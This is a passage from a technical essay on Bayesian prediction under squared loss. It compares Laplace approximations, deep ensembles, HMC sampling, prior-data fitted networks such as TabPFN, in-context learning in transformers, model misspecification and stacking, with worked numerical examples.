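Averaging predictions over samples from a Gaussian at the mode can also be worse than using the mode's prediction. Suppose the model is $y = abx$ plus noise, with standard Gaussian priors on $a$ and $b$, and the data establish almost exactly that $ab=1$. One mode is then at $a=b=1$, and the plausible settings lie close to the curve $ab=1$. The Gaussian at the mode instead extends along the straight line $a=1+t$, $b=1-t$, with a variance of 1/4 for $t$. The product on that line is $1-t^2$, which averages 0.75, so the averaged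 prediction has a slope of 0.75. The mode and the posterior predictive mean both give a slope of almost exactly 1.

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the same effect in neural networks, where nonlinearity can push the average prediction away from the mode's prediction and make it worse. The linearised version became popular because it avoids this by keeping the mode's prediction, along with any error in it.

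### Ensembles and the ambiguity decomposition

The simplest alternative is to train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the outputs. The result is called a deep ensemble. It needs no special training method, but *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an ensemble of $M$ networks requires storing $M$ full sets of parameters. Every prediction also requires running all $M$ networks.

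An exact identity explains why averaging helps. Let the members predict $f_1,\dots,f_M$, give them weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, and let $\bar f=\sum_k w_kf_k$ be the weighted average. For any outcome $y$, write $f_k-y=(f_k-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$, square it, and take the weighted average:

$$\sum_k w_k(f_k-y)^2 = \sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f-y)\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar f) + (\bar f-y)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the weighted deviations from $\bar f$ cancel. Rearranging gives the **ambiguity decomposition**:

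$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-y)^2}_{\text{average error of the members}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{spread of the members}}.$$

The squared error of an average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions, measured as the variance around their average. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in 1995, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) recounts. If three members predict 2, 4 and 9, their average is 5 and their spread is 8.67. When the outcome is 6, the members' squared errors average 9.67 and the average prediction has a squared error of 1. When the outcome is 20, these errors are 233.67 and 225, so the difference is again 8.67. The average prediction can still have a larger error than the best member. When the outcome is 20, the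 member that predicts 9 has a squared error of 121.

The derivation doesn't use a prior, likelihood or posterior. It holds for any true value and any weights that add up to 1. If no weight is negative, the squared error of the averaged prediction is at most the weighted average of the members' squared errors. An ensemble can therefore reduce squared error even if its members don't approximate posterior draws.

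A change that increases the spread among an ensemble's members can also make them less accurate. *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, notes that the ensemble's error falls only if the spread increases by more than the members' average error. For example, adding independent random noise of variance $c$ to every member's prediction raises the expected average error by $c$ but the expected spread by only $c(1-1/M)$, so the expected error of an equally weighted ensemble rises by $c/M$.

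### Whether ensemble members are posterior draws

The decomposition guarantees that an ensemble does at least as well as its average member, but not that it comes close to the posterior predictive mean. For 2 failures in 15 tests, a hundred runs of gradient descent all end at 0.133, so their average is also 0.133. In linear regression with the right weight decay, all runs also end at the same point, but that point gives the posterior predictive mean. Both ensembles lack the spread of a set of posterior draws, but only the regression ensemble is optimal under squared loss.

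Results for particular networks also vary. In the noiseless quadratic network that Maillard and colleagues studied, the average over starting points matched the optimum. For very wide networks, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) approximates the distribution of trained classifiers by a Gaussian centred on the posterior mode, as the Laplace approximation is. Under this approximation, averaging more classifiers moves the average towards the mode rather than the posterior mean.

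Zanger and colleagues constructed a different training procedure that, unlike ordinary ensembling, is guaranteed to give exact posterior draws in the infinite-width limit. It trains one network to match a specially designed random function on the training inputs. In that limit, the difference between the two at other inputs has the same distribution as the difference between a posterior draw and the posterior mean.

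### A large test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A direct way to judge methods that use less compute is to compare them with samples drawn as accurately as possible from a real network's posterior. Izmailov and colleagues drew such samples in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), running HMC on hundreds of specialised processors and computing every gradient on the full training set. Their tests included CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kind of photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions.

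| Method | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| One network, standard training | 83.44% | 71.04% |

A mean-field variational network reached 86.45% on ordinary images. HMC sampling was the most accurate method on these images, six percentage points above standard training, but the ensemble was five points above it. On corrupted images, sampling was no better than a single network and six points worse than the ensemble. These are classification accuracies, so they are only indirect evidence about squared error.

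A follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), found a much larger gap for one corruption. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the posterior mode 69%. The paper attributes this to input directions that don't vary in the training data, such as a pixel that is black in every training image. The data give no information about the weights attached to that pixel, so those weights keep their prior distribution and take random values in posterior draws. At the mode, weight decay has set them to zero. If the pixel isn't black in a corrupted test image, the random weights add noise to every sampled network's output, while the pixel has no effect on the mode's output. A prior with low variance for the weights along these directions improved the results.

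### Whether the chains mixed

In the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the HMC chains did not cover the posterior properly. He reasons that ordinary training can't beat Bayesian updating, so if Bayesian updating generalises worse in an experiment, the sampler must be faulty. He suspects that the chains jumped quickly between regions and spent too little time in the large ones, which contain the simpler functions.

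His main evidence is a diagnostic called $\hat R$, which compares the pooled variance of several chains with the variance within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains look alike. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the values for predicted probabilities were below 1.1. Most values for individual weights were also small, but some were very large. Izmailov and colleagues reported this themselves and concluded that the chains do not mix perfectly in weight space.

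Bushnaq is right about the weights, but his conclusion doesn't follow. On ordinary images, HMC generalised better than standard training by six percentage points, so the result he wants to explain occurs only on corrupted images. Those test images come from a different process from the training images, so the Bayesian average isn't guaranteed to predict better. The follow-up also found a cause in the prior that would remain even with perfect sampling.

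Poor mixing of the weights also need not affect the predictions. If one chain stays near a network and another stays near a copy of it with two hidden units swapped, their weights never mix, but their predictions have the same distribution. Fast jumping would not produce the error that Bushnaq describes, because a chain with a correct acceptance test that jumps freely between regions visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Chains sample the regions in the wrong proportions when they jump too rarely.

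All the chains could have missed the same region and still agreed, because $\hat R$ detects only differences between chains. The experiment is good evidence that averaging many plausible networks helped on ordinary images, but weaker evidence that the average was the exact posterior predictive mean.

Later work with far more chains suggests that, as chains are added, predictions stabilize long before the weights do. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) ran up to 10,000 chains on small networks. The log predictive density, a score for the whole predicted distribution, mostly levelled off after 10 to 20 chains and improved slowly after that.

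### Sampling against ensembles in regression

Kobialka and colleagues also compared the methods on four regression problems, which are more relevant to squared loss. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 units and about 700 parameters. The table shows root-mean-square errors averaged over three splits of the data. The Laplace method was applied only to the last layer. The network's output is linear in that layer's weights, so the method's average prediction is the same as that of one trained network.

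| Data set | One network (Laplace) | Mean-field variational | Ensemble of 10 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.237 | 0.276 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Bike rentals | 0.252 | 0.318 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| Concrete strength | 0.482 | 0.350 | 0.297 | 0.270 |
| Building energy | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

Sampling gave a squared error 53% lower than the ensemble's on the airfoil data, 17% lower on concrete and 33% lower on energy. Its error on bike rentals was 7% higher, a difference within the variation between splits. The sampler started from trained networks, as in Sommer and colleagues' procedure.

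Sampling also had a lower error than the ensemble on the airfoil data when both used the same computing time. Each chain took about 12 times as long as training one network, so Kobialka and colleagues compared 10 chains with an ensemble of 125 networks. The error was 0.1415 for sampling and 0.2870 for the ensemble, so sampling had about a quarter of the squared error. In a larger test on bike rentals, the error was 0.2258 for 1,000 chains and 0.2508 for 1,000 networks.

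Better averaging may not fully explain the sampled networks' advantage. On the airfoil data, the ensemble did worse than the single network. An ensemble can't do worse than its average member, so its members must have been worse on average than that network, probably because early stopping ended their training sooner. The chains continued from those members for tens of thousands of steps, so some of their advantage may come from a better fit. A fairer test would use ensemble members that fit the training data as well as the sampled networks do.

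These small networks are also a weak baseline for the problem. On the airfoil benchmark in *bde* (2026), a software package for this kind of sampling, a deep ensemble had an error of 0.365, while XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had an error of 0.203.

Another recent comparison is less favourable to sampling. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) compared a specially designed Bayesian network with deep ensembles of 5 to 100 networks. The Bayesian network had lower error on the abalone data (2.053 against 2.121) and Boston house prices (3.654 against 3.922), and the ensemble had lower error on car fuel economy (2.257 against 2.386). All three differences are smaller than the standard deviation over the five trials. The networks also had different architectures, so we can't isolate the effect of the averaging method.

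*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studied larger networks that classify rows in tables of data. Ensembles of separately trained networks improved on their average member at every size tested, by 1.7 to 3.1% in log predictive density on tables no larger than those in training. Samplers that started from trained networks and explored the region around each one eliminated less of the removable error than the ensembles did, so for these networks the differences between separately trained solutions mattered more than the uncertainty around each solution. For the small regression networks, most of the improvement over a single network came from ensembling on the concrete and energy data, but all of it came from sampling on the airfoil data.

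Sampling also takes more computation at prediction time. If ten chains each keep 1,000 draws, every new input must be run through 10,000 networks, compared with ten for the ensemble. Most of those draws are probably unnecessary for squared loss, since ten independent posterior draws already come within 10% of the minimum excess error. However, successive draws from one chain are far from independent. Even if the draws are thinned well, each prediction still requires running several networks.

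## Training one network across many datasets to output the posterior mean

Every method so far has to start again for each new data set, and sampling and ensembles also run several networks for each prediction. Another approach does most of its computation before any real data arrive, by simulating a huge number of data sets and training a single network to predict from each of them. Under squared loss, the best such network outputs the posterior predictive mean.

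### The training objective

The prior and the likelihood enter only through a simulator, a program that generates artificial data. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Use $\theta$ to generate a data set $D$, a test input $x$ and its outcome $y$.
3. Feed $D$ and $x$ to a network with weights $\phi$, which outputs a prediction $g_\phi(D,x)$.
4. Take a gradient step on $\phi$ to reduce $(g_\phi(D,x)-y)^2$.

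The network never receives $\theta$. After training, its weights stay fixed, and a real data set is just another input.

For the part that passed three tests, the simulator draws a failure rate uniformly between 0 and 1, runs three tests, then runs a fourth, whose result is the outcome to predict. The "network" is a table of four numbers, one for each possible count of failures in the first three tests. Each simulated part moves one of these numbers a little towards 1 if it fails the fourth test and towards 0 if it passes. With small steps, the number for three passes settles near the average fourth result among all simulated parts that passed three times. A million simulations contain about 250,000 such parts, and about 20% of them fail the fourth test. The table ends up close to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the values given by the rule of succession, without any step that calculates a posterior.

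The general proof uses the fact that the simulator could work in a different order without changing the mix of examples. It could draw $D$ first, then $\theta$ from the posterior given $D$, then $y$. For any fixed $D$ and $x$, the outcomes therefore follow the posterior predictive distribution, and the earlier proof for squared loss applies to each $D$ and $x$ separately. With $m(x,D)$ for the posterior predictive mean,

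$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_\phi(D,x)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,D)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(g_\phi(D,x)-m(x,D))^2\big].$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so it sets a floor on the loss. The second is zero only if the network outputs the posterior predictive mean for essentially every data set the simulator can produce. The training loss minus this floor is the network's average squared distance from that mean. For the parts, the floor is 0.20, so a network with a loss of 0.21 is typically about 0.1 away from the best prediction.

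Gradient descent still returns a single setting of the weights, but that setting is now a rule for turning data sets into predictions, whereas in ordinary training it is one hypothesis about the data. The best rule can output a number that no hypothesis predicts. For the three hypotheses that predicted 10, 0 and 0, the best rule outputs 4.

Training the network in the same way with log loss teaches it to output the whole posterior predictive distribution instead of only the mean. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) state in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe* that the trained network's output equals this distribution if the network has enough capacity, the simulated data is unlimited and optimisation is perfect. Real training never fully meets these conditions.

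### Linear regression under two priors

Linear regression is a good test because the optimal prediction has a formula. Each hypothesis, or task, is a vector of coefficients $t$, and outcomes are $y = t\cdot x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$.

If the simulator draws every coefficient from a standard Gaussian, the best network performs ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. The ridge estimate is both the posterior mean and the posterior mode.

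Suppose instead that somebody draws $M$ tasks once, keeps them, and has the simulator pick from this pool at random. The prior is now the pool, and the best prediction uses

$$\hat t = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where the inner sum runs over the examples in the data set. This is the posterior-weighted average of the tasks in the pool. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, called it the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor. "Pool average" is a shorter name for it.

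Suppose there is one coefficient, the pool contains −1, 0.5 and 2, the noise variance is 0.5, and the only example is $y=1$ at $x=1$. The unnormalized weights are then 0.018, 0.779 and 0.368, and the weighted average of the pool is 0.95, while ridge regression gives 0.67. At $x=1$, predicting 0.67 instead of 0.95 raises the excess error by 15% if the true task came from the pool, while predicting 0.95 instead of 0.67 raises it by 24% if the task was drawn fresh from the Gaussian.

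The two formulas converge as the pool grows. But for any finite pool, the pool average has the lower training loss, so a perfectly trained network would always output it.

### What trained transformers do

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on this problem. The network reads the examples as a sequence and predicts each outcome from the examples before it, without changing any weights, which is called in-context learning. With few tasks in the pool, the trained networks behaved like the pool average. With many, they behaved like ridge regression, even though the pool average would have had a lower training loss. This is the "non-Bayesian" behaviour in the title.

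Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed the networks throughout training. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of up to 16 examples, with eight coefficients and noise variance 0.125, and varied the number of tasks in the pool from 1 to 32,768. They compared each network's predictions with those of both formulas.

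| Tasks in the pool | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Heads straight for the pool average | Pool average |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then moves away | Pool average |
| 182 and 256 | Approaches ridge regression, then partly moves away | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Heads straight for ridge regression | Ridge regression |

With pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks from the Gaussian falls and then rises during training, while the network gets steadily better at its training problem. Stopping early would have given better predictions for new tasks.

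Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with singular learning theory's trade-off between loss and learning coefficient, in which ridge regression is the simpler solution and the pool average is the more accurate one. Their estimates fit this explanation, since the learning coefficient of the pool-average networks rose with pool size and overtook that of the ridge networks at about the size where the detour began. But the theory also implies that every network should eventually leave ridge regression, and no network trained on more than 362 tasks did. They could not tell whether the cause was too little capacity, too little training, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

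#### Ridge regression as an unfinished pool average

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a simpler explanation. They studied kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, as very wide networks do. On this problem it learns the pool average piece by piece, starting with the simplest pieces. First it predicts with the average task in the pool. Next it learns a term proportional to

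$$\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_{\text{new}}.$$

With Gaussian inputs, the sum points roughly in the direction of the true task, whether or not that task is in the pool, so this term is already close to ridge regression. The later pieces depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as its skewness and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). A Gaussian has no such extra structure, so these pieces help only on tasks from the pool and hurt on new ones. In a network with fixed random features, the error on new tasks was lowest after roughly a million training samples and rose after about ten million.

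Turnbull and Simon tested this account on 12-layer transformers, keeping the number of tasks at 256 and changing only the pool's kurtosis. With an ordinary pool, the transformers approached ridge regression and then moved towards the pool average. With 30% of the usual kurtosis this shift came later, and with none it did not come during the run. In another test, a fixed-feature network trained on four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, predicted well on new tasks after a billion samples. So performance on new tasks depends on how closely the pool resembles a Gaussian, and the number of tasks matters mainly because large random pools resemble one more closely. The experiments cover only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs.

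#### Data sets that the prior rules out

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the region the tasks came from rather than the number of tasks. Each task was a unit vector in ten dimensions, drawn from a cap around one pole of the sphere. Without noise, transformers trained on caps reaching up to about 120° from the pole did well only on tasks inside the cap, while those trained on wider caps did well on the whole sphere. With noise variance 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

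Outside the cap, the transformers beat the Bayes-optimal estimator for their training prior, which gives no probability to tasks there, however strongly the data support them. Goddard and colleagues attribute the result to the transformers' failure to fit the Bayesian solution, but this failure barely raises the training loss. With 50 examples, a data set that clearly comes from outside the cap practically never occurs in training, so the training loss barely constrains the network's output on one. That output depends on the architecture and the path that training took, and it is not guaranteed to be good.

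One network can also use different methods for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) examines the internal activations of transformers trained on finite pools of tasks. For sequences from the pool, the activations were a weighted mixture of one direction per task, with weights close to the posterior probabilities. For new tasks, the useful information lay in directions nearly perpendicular to these, which appeared only when the pool was large enough.

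#### Simple and complex tasks together

A prior can also mix families of different complexity. Suppose half of the simulated coins are fair and the other half have a heads rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The probability of getting 6 heads in 10 flips is 0.205 for a fair coin and 0.091 for the uniform family, which spreads its probability evenly over the eleven possible counts. After seeing 6 heads, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.69, and the best prediction for the next flip is 0.53, compared with 0.58 under the uniform family alone.

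Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found that transformers learn this preference. They trained on a mixture of two kinds of random sequence. In the first, each symbol depends on the previous symbol, and in the second, on the previous three. The second kind includes the first as a special case, but when given a sequence of the first kind, the trained network based its predictions on pairs of adjacent symbols.

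#### How much the comparison of predictions can show

All these studies judge a network partly by comparing its predictions with a formula. Aswadi and colleagues point out that matching predictions don't prove that the network represents the right posterior, because different posteriors can have the same mean, although only the mean matters under squared loss. To test the posterior more directly, they had a trained network generate many long continuations of the same sequence and recorded the long-run frequency in each. If the network is exactly Bayesian, these frequencies are draws from the posterior. For a network trained on coins whose heads rates were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and given 5 heads in 32 flips, the frequencies closely followed the correct Beta$(6,28)$ posterior.

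The capacity a network needs also depends on the prior. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) analyses simplified transformers that can pass only a limited amount of information from the examples to the prediction. For Gaussian priors, one layer does as well as many, because the most useful measurements don't depend on the data. For priors shaped like a branching tree, several layers do better, because the output of one layer can determine which branch the next one examines.

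### Prior-data fitted networks

The method is widely used on tables of data, such as patients' records or measurements of materials. Müller and coauthors proposed the **prior-data fitted network**, which is trained on simulated data sets to approximate the posterior predictive distribution. The best-known one is TabPFN. Its first version, from 2022, handled classification with up to 1,000 training rows and 100 columns, and its second added regression, according to *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model* (2026).

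TabPFN's prior consists largely of structural causal models, which here are random programs that compute some columns of a table from others and add noise. *TabClustPFN*, a paper that adapts the method to clustering, puts the number of simulated training sets for TabPFN at about 130 million. (*TabClustPFN* (2026) also lists nonlinear interactions and uneven noise among the features that the prior imitates.)

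Prior Labs released the latest version, TabPFN-3.5, in September 2026. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), it has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. For regression it outputs probabilities for a fixed set of ranges of the target, and the mean of that distribution is its estimate of the posterior predictive mean. By default it averages eight runs on differently permuted copies of the table. If the prior treats all orderings alike, the exact posterior mean is the same for every copy, so any spread between the runs is approximation error, and averaging removes part of it.

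On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, TabPFN-3.5 beat Google's TabFM by 84 Elo points, or about a 62% win rate on the usual scale. It beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many conventional models, by 130 points in a fifth of the time. Competition is close, and Kong (2026) reports in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's model leads the single models on TabArena and attributes this to a broader mix of simulated training data.

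The method predicts well on real tables, but these results don't measure how close the networks come to the exact posterior predictive mean, which nobody can compute for such a prior. A strong score could come from approximating the posterior predictive mean closely under a mediocre prior or roughly under a good one.

#### When the prior doesn't match

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents a competing set of models, states the main condition: such a network works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from the prior. In the parts example, a network trained on uniform failure rates outputs 0.2 for a part that has passed three tests. If the part comes from the good factory, the right answer is 1/103, and the mismatch makes the excess error almost 400 times the minimum error. Training on more simulations from the same prior would only bring the output closer to 0.2.

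Because this uniform prior gives some density to every failure rate, an exact Bayesian would recover from it as the tests accumulated, but a trained network may not. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior* (2026) cites Nagler's theoretical result that building the right symmetries into a network doesn't guarantee that it will converge on the truth when real tasks differ from the simulated ones.

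TabPFN's weaknesses fit this picture. It ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark with harder tables. But tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still do best on large tables, on tables whose test rows come later than the training rows, and on tables whose test rows come from a group absent from training, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs responded to the problem of unseen groups by adding simulated tables with such groups to the prior. TabPFN-3.5 now matches the best competitors on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows.

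### One pass over fresh data

Developers of large language models often have enough text to train on each piece only once. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that in this case Bayesian averaging neither reduces overfitting nor improves calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies).

When a network trains on the same data many times, it minimises the loss on those particular examples. The minimum puts all the probability on the outcomes that happened to occur, so the network becomes overconfident. Bayesian averaging avoids this by minimising the expected loss on new data, averaged over the posterior. When the network sees each example only once, every batch is new to it and independent of its current weights. The gradient computed from the batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data, so ordinary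 training already optimises the objective that Bayesian averaging was supposed to provide.

The part that passed three tests shows a gap in this argument. Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimated failure rate of 0.5 and, after each test, moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the result (a gradient step on the squared error). With fractions of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the estimate goes to 0 after the first test and stays there. With fractions of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, it goes to 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. Both runs make one pass over fresh data with unbiased gradients, but the starting point and learning rates act as a prior. The first run ends at the failure frequency, which is the posterior mode, and the second at the posterior predictive mean.

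Unbiased slopes point towards the lowest loss on new data, but three of them aren't enough to reach it. Training in a single pass removes the error from reusing examples but leaves the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, which depends on the amount of data. For failure rates, the mode's disadvantage shrinks as tests accumulate, so Aitchison's practical conclusion holds for this problem when data are plentiful. He limits his claim to that case and says that Bayesian methods remain useful where training needs several passes, and essential in science, where data are finite.

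A training set can be data-rich as a whole but contain little data on a particular question. A language model may train on trillions of words that include only three reports on some obscure part, which leaves it in much the same position as the engineer for that part. Good calibration, which Aitchison cites for the pretrained version of GPT-4, doesn't show that a model uses such sparse evidence well. A forecaster who gives the overall failure rate for every part is perfectly calibrated on average but ignores all the evidence about each one.

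The argument applies best to simulated tasks, since a simulator can supply unlimited new examples. With that much data, there is little reason to average over the weights $\phi$, and the trained network itself averages over hypotheses. But new examples are not enough if they keep coming from the same hypotheses. Carroll and colleagues' transformers can train on new sequences at every step and still specialise to the 128 tasks in their pool.

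## Predicting when every hypothesis is wrong

The posterior predictive mean is guaranteed to be the best prediction only when expected loss is computed from the forecaster's own prior and likelihood. Suppose every hypothesis is wrong, and the outcomes at some input actually have mean $\mu^*$. Predicting $a$ then gives an expected squared error that is $(a-\mu^*)^2$ above the minimum, so the best prediction is the one closest to $\mu^*$. That may be the posterior predictive mean, the mode prediction or neither.

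Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the distribution that generated the data, as is usual with real data. A wrong prior does less harm than a wrong likelihood because, in models with a fixed number of parameters, its influence fades as data accumulate, while more data generally don't correct a wrong likelihood.

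Even when every hypothesis is wrong, the squared error of the averaged prediction is at most the weighted average of the hypotheses' squared errors. This follows from the ambiguity decomposition, which holds whatever the truth is. The guarantee is weak if most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict poorly.

### The closest hypothesis

The **Kullback–Leibler divergence** of a hypothesis $\theta$ from the true distribution $p^*$ is the extra log loss, on average, from forecasting with $\theta$ instead of $p^*$:

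$$D(p^*\,\|\,\theta) = \int p^*(y)\,\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y\mid\theta)}\,dy.$$

It is zero if $\theta$ matches the truth and positive otherwise. (Variational inference uses the same formula with the approximation in the first place, and the order matters.)

Each observation $y$ changes the log-odds of $\theta$ against another hypothesis $\theta'$ by $\ln\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y\mid\theta')}$. The average change is $D(p^*\|\theta') - D(p^*\|\theta)$, so the log-odds drift towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. If the list of hypotheses is finite and one has the smallest divergence, its posterior probability tends to 1. The posterior predictive mean and the mode prediction then agree, and both can be wrong.

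Jewson describes the same result for continuous parameters. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the closest parameter value, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between data sets.

The closest hypothesis in this sense need not have the lowest squared error. Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the model assumes a density proportional to $e^{-|y-\theta|}$ around an unknown centre $\theta$. The divergence is smallest at the median of the outcomes, 0.69, so with unlimited data the posterior mean and mode both converge to that value, giving an excess squared error of 0.094. A model with Gaussian noise of fixed variance also assumes the wrong shape, but its estimate converges to 1. Its log loss is an increasing linear function of squared error, so the closest hypothesis also has the lowest squared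 error.

### A truth between two hypotheses

Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable before we see any data. One predicts 0, the other predicts 1, and both assume Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise does have variance 1, but the true mean is 0.6.

The divergences are $0.6^2/2 = 0.18$ and $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$, so the log-odds for 1 grow by 0.1 per observation on average. After 10 observations, the log-odds are typically 1 and the posterior mean prediction is 0.73. After 100, the log-odds are typically 10 and the prediction is almost exactly 1. The excess error rises from 0.01 before any data, when the prediction is 0.5, to 0.16. A fixed mixture with weight 0.4 on 0 and 0.6 on 1 would have no excess error.

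The forecaster cannot detect this from the posterior. After 100 typical observations, the posterior variance of the prediction is about 0.00005, and the forecaster would calculate that as the remaining excess error.

Individual samples vary a lot around the typical one, since each observation adds noise of variance 1 to the log-odds. The log-odds favour 0 in 38% of samples of 10 and in 16% of samples of 100. The expected excess errors over many samples are:

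| Observations | Posterior average | Posterior mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The posterior mean predicts better than the posterior mode at first, because averaging two wrong hypotheses' predictions helps when the truth lies between them. This advantage disappears as the posterior concentrates on one hypothesis.

A posterior can also put nearly all its weight on one hypothesis when every hypothesis is equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and a model with only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. In 100 flips it is ordinary to get ten more heads than tails, or the reverse, which gives odds of about a million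 to one for one of the hypotheses. The posterior average then predicts a probability of heads of about 80% or 20% for a fair coin.

### A model that overstates the noise

The average did at least as well as the mode in the previous example, but it can also do much worse. Suppose the two hypotheses still predict 0 and 1, but the true mean is now 1, so the second hypothesis predicts the mean exactly. The noise has variance 1, but both hypotheses assume it is 100.

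Each observation now adds only 0.005 to the log-odds on average, a hundredth of the correct amount. After 10 observations the posterior average predicts about 0.51, for an excess error of 0.24. Overstating the noise doesn't change which hypothesis is more probable, so it doesn't change the mode. In about 94% of samples the mode predicts 1, and its expected excess error is 0.057.

With the right noise variance, the average would have had an expected excess error of 0.042, while the mode's would still have been 0.057. The average therefore does worse than the mode only because the likelihood is wrong. More data fix this here, but slowly. The average's excess error is still 0.14 after 100 observations and falls below 0.0001 after 1,000.

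Solomonoff's argument doesn't rule out this slow start. Part of it still holds when every hypothesis is wrong. For any sequence of outcomes, the total log loss of the posterior predictive distribution exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight $w$ by at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is 0.69 in this example. But when the assumed noise variance is 100, a prediction that is off by 1 adds only about 0.005 to the log loss, so the bound allows many bad predictions. Poland and Hutter assume that the true process is on the list. They state that this assumption is essential in general, although predictions remain good if something on the list is close enough to the truth in a suitable sense.

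### Choosing weights by prediction error

Posterior weights measure how probable it is that each hypothesis generated all the data. **Stacking** instead chooses the weights that would have predicted best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, trace the method to Wolpert in 1992 and Breiman in 1996. For squared error it has two steps:

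1. Fit each model $k$ with observation $i$ left out, and record its prediction $\hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)$ for that observation. Repeat for every $i$.
2. Choose weights that minimize
$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i - \sum_k w_k\,\hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)\Big)^2, \qquad w_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Leaving each observation out prevents a flexible model from earning weight by memorizing the data.

When the two hypotheses predict 0 and 1, there are no parameters to fit, and stacking's weight on the second is the sample average, cut off at 0 and 1. With a true mean of 0.6, the expected excess error is 0.08 after 10 observations, 0.01 after 100 and 0.001 after 1,000. Stacking also handles the example with overstated noise, because the assumed noise variance doesn't enter the formula. Its expected excess error there is 0.05 after 10 observations, slightly below that of the mode.

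Yao and colleagues tried a larger version with eight hypotheses, each predicting a different whole number from 1 to 8, and a true mean of 3.4. The posterior concentrated on 3, and both forms of stacking they tested had a lower squared error than the posterior average. They then added copies of the hypothesis that predicts 4, each with its own share of the prior. The copies drew more and more posterior weight towards 4 and made the average worse, but left stacking unchanged because they added no new predictions.

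A model's posterior probability also depends heavily on the prior over its parameters. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that the data constrain to between −1 and 1. Widening its Gaussian prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 hardly changes the model's predictions but cuts its posterior probability by a factor of about 10. Stacking weights depend on the predictions, so they hardly change.

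#### What stacking costs

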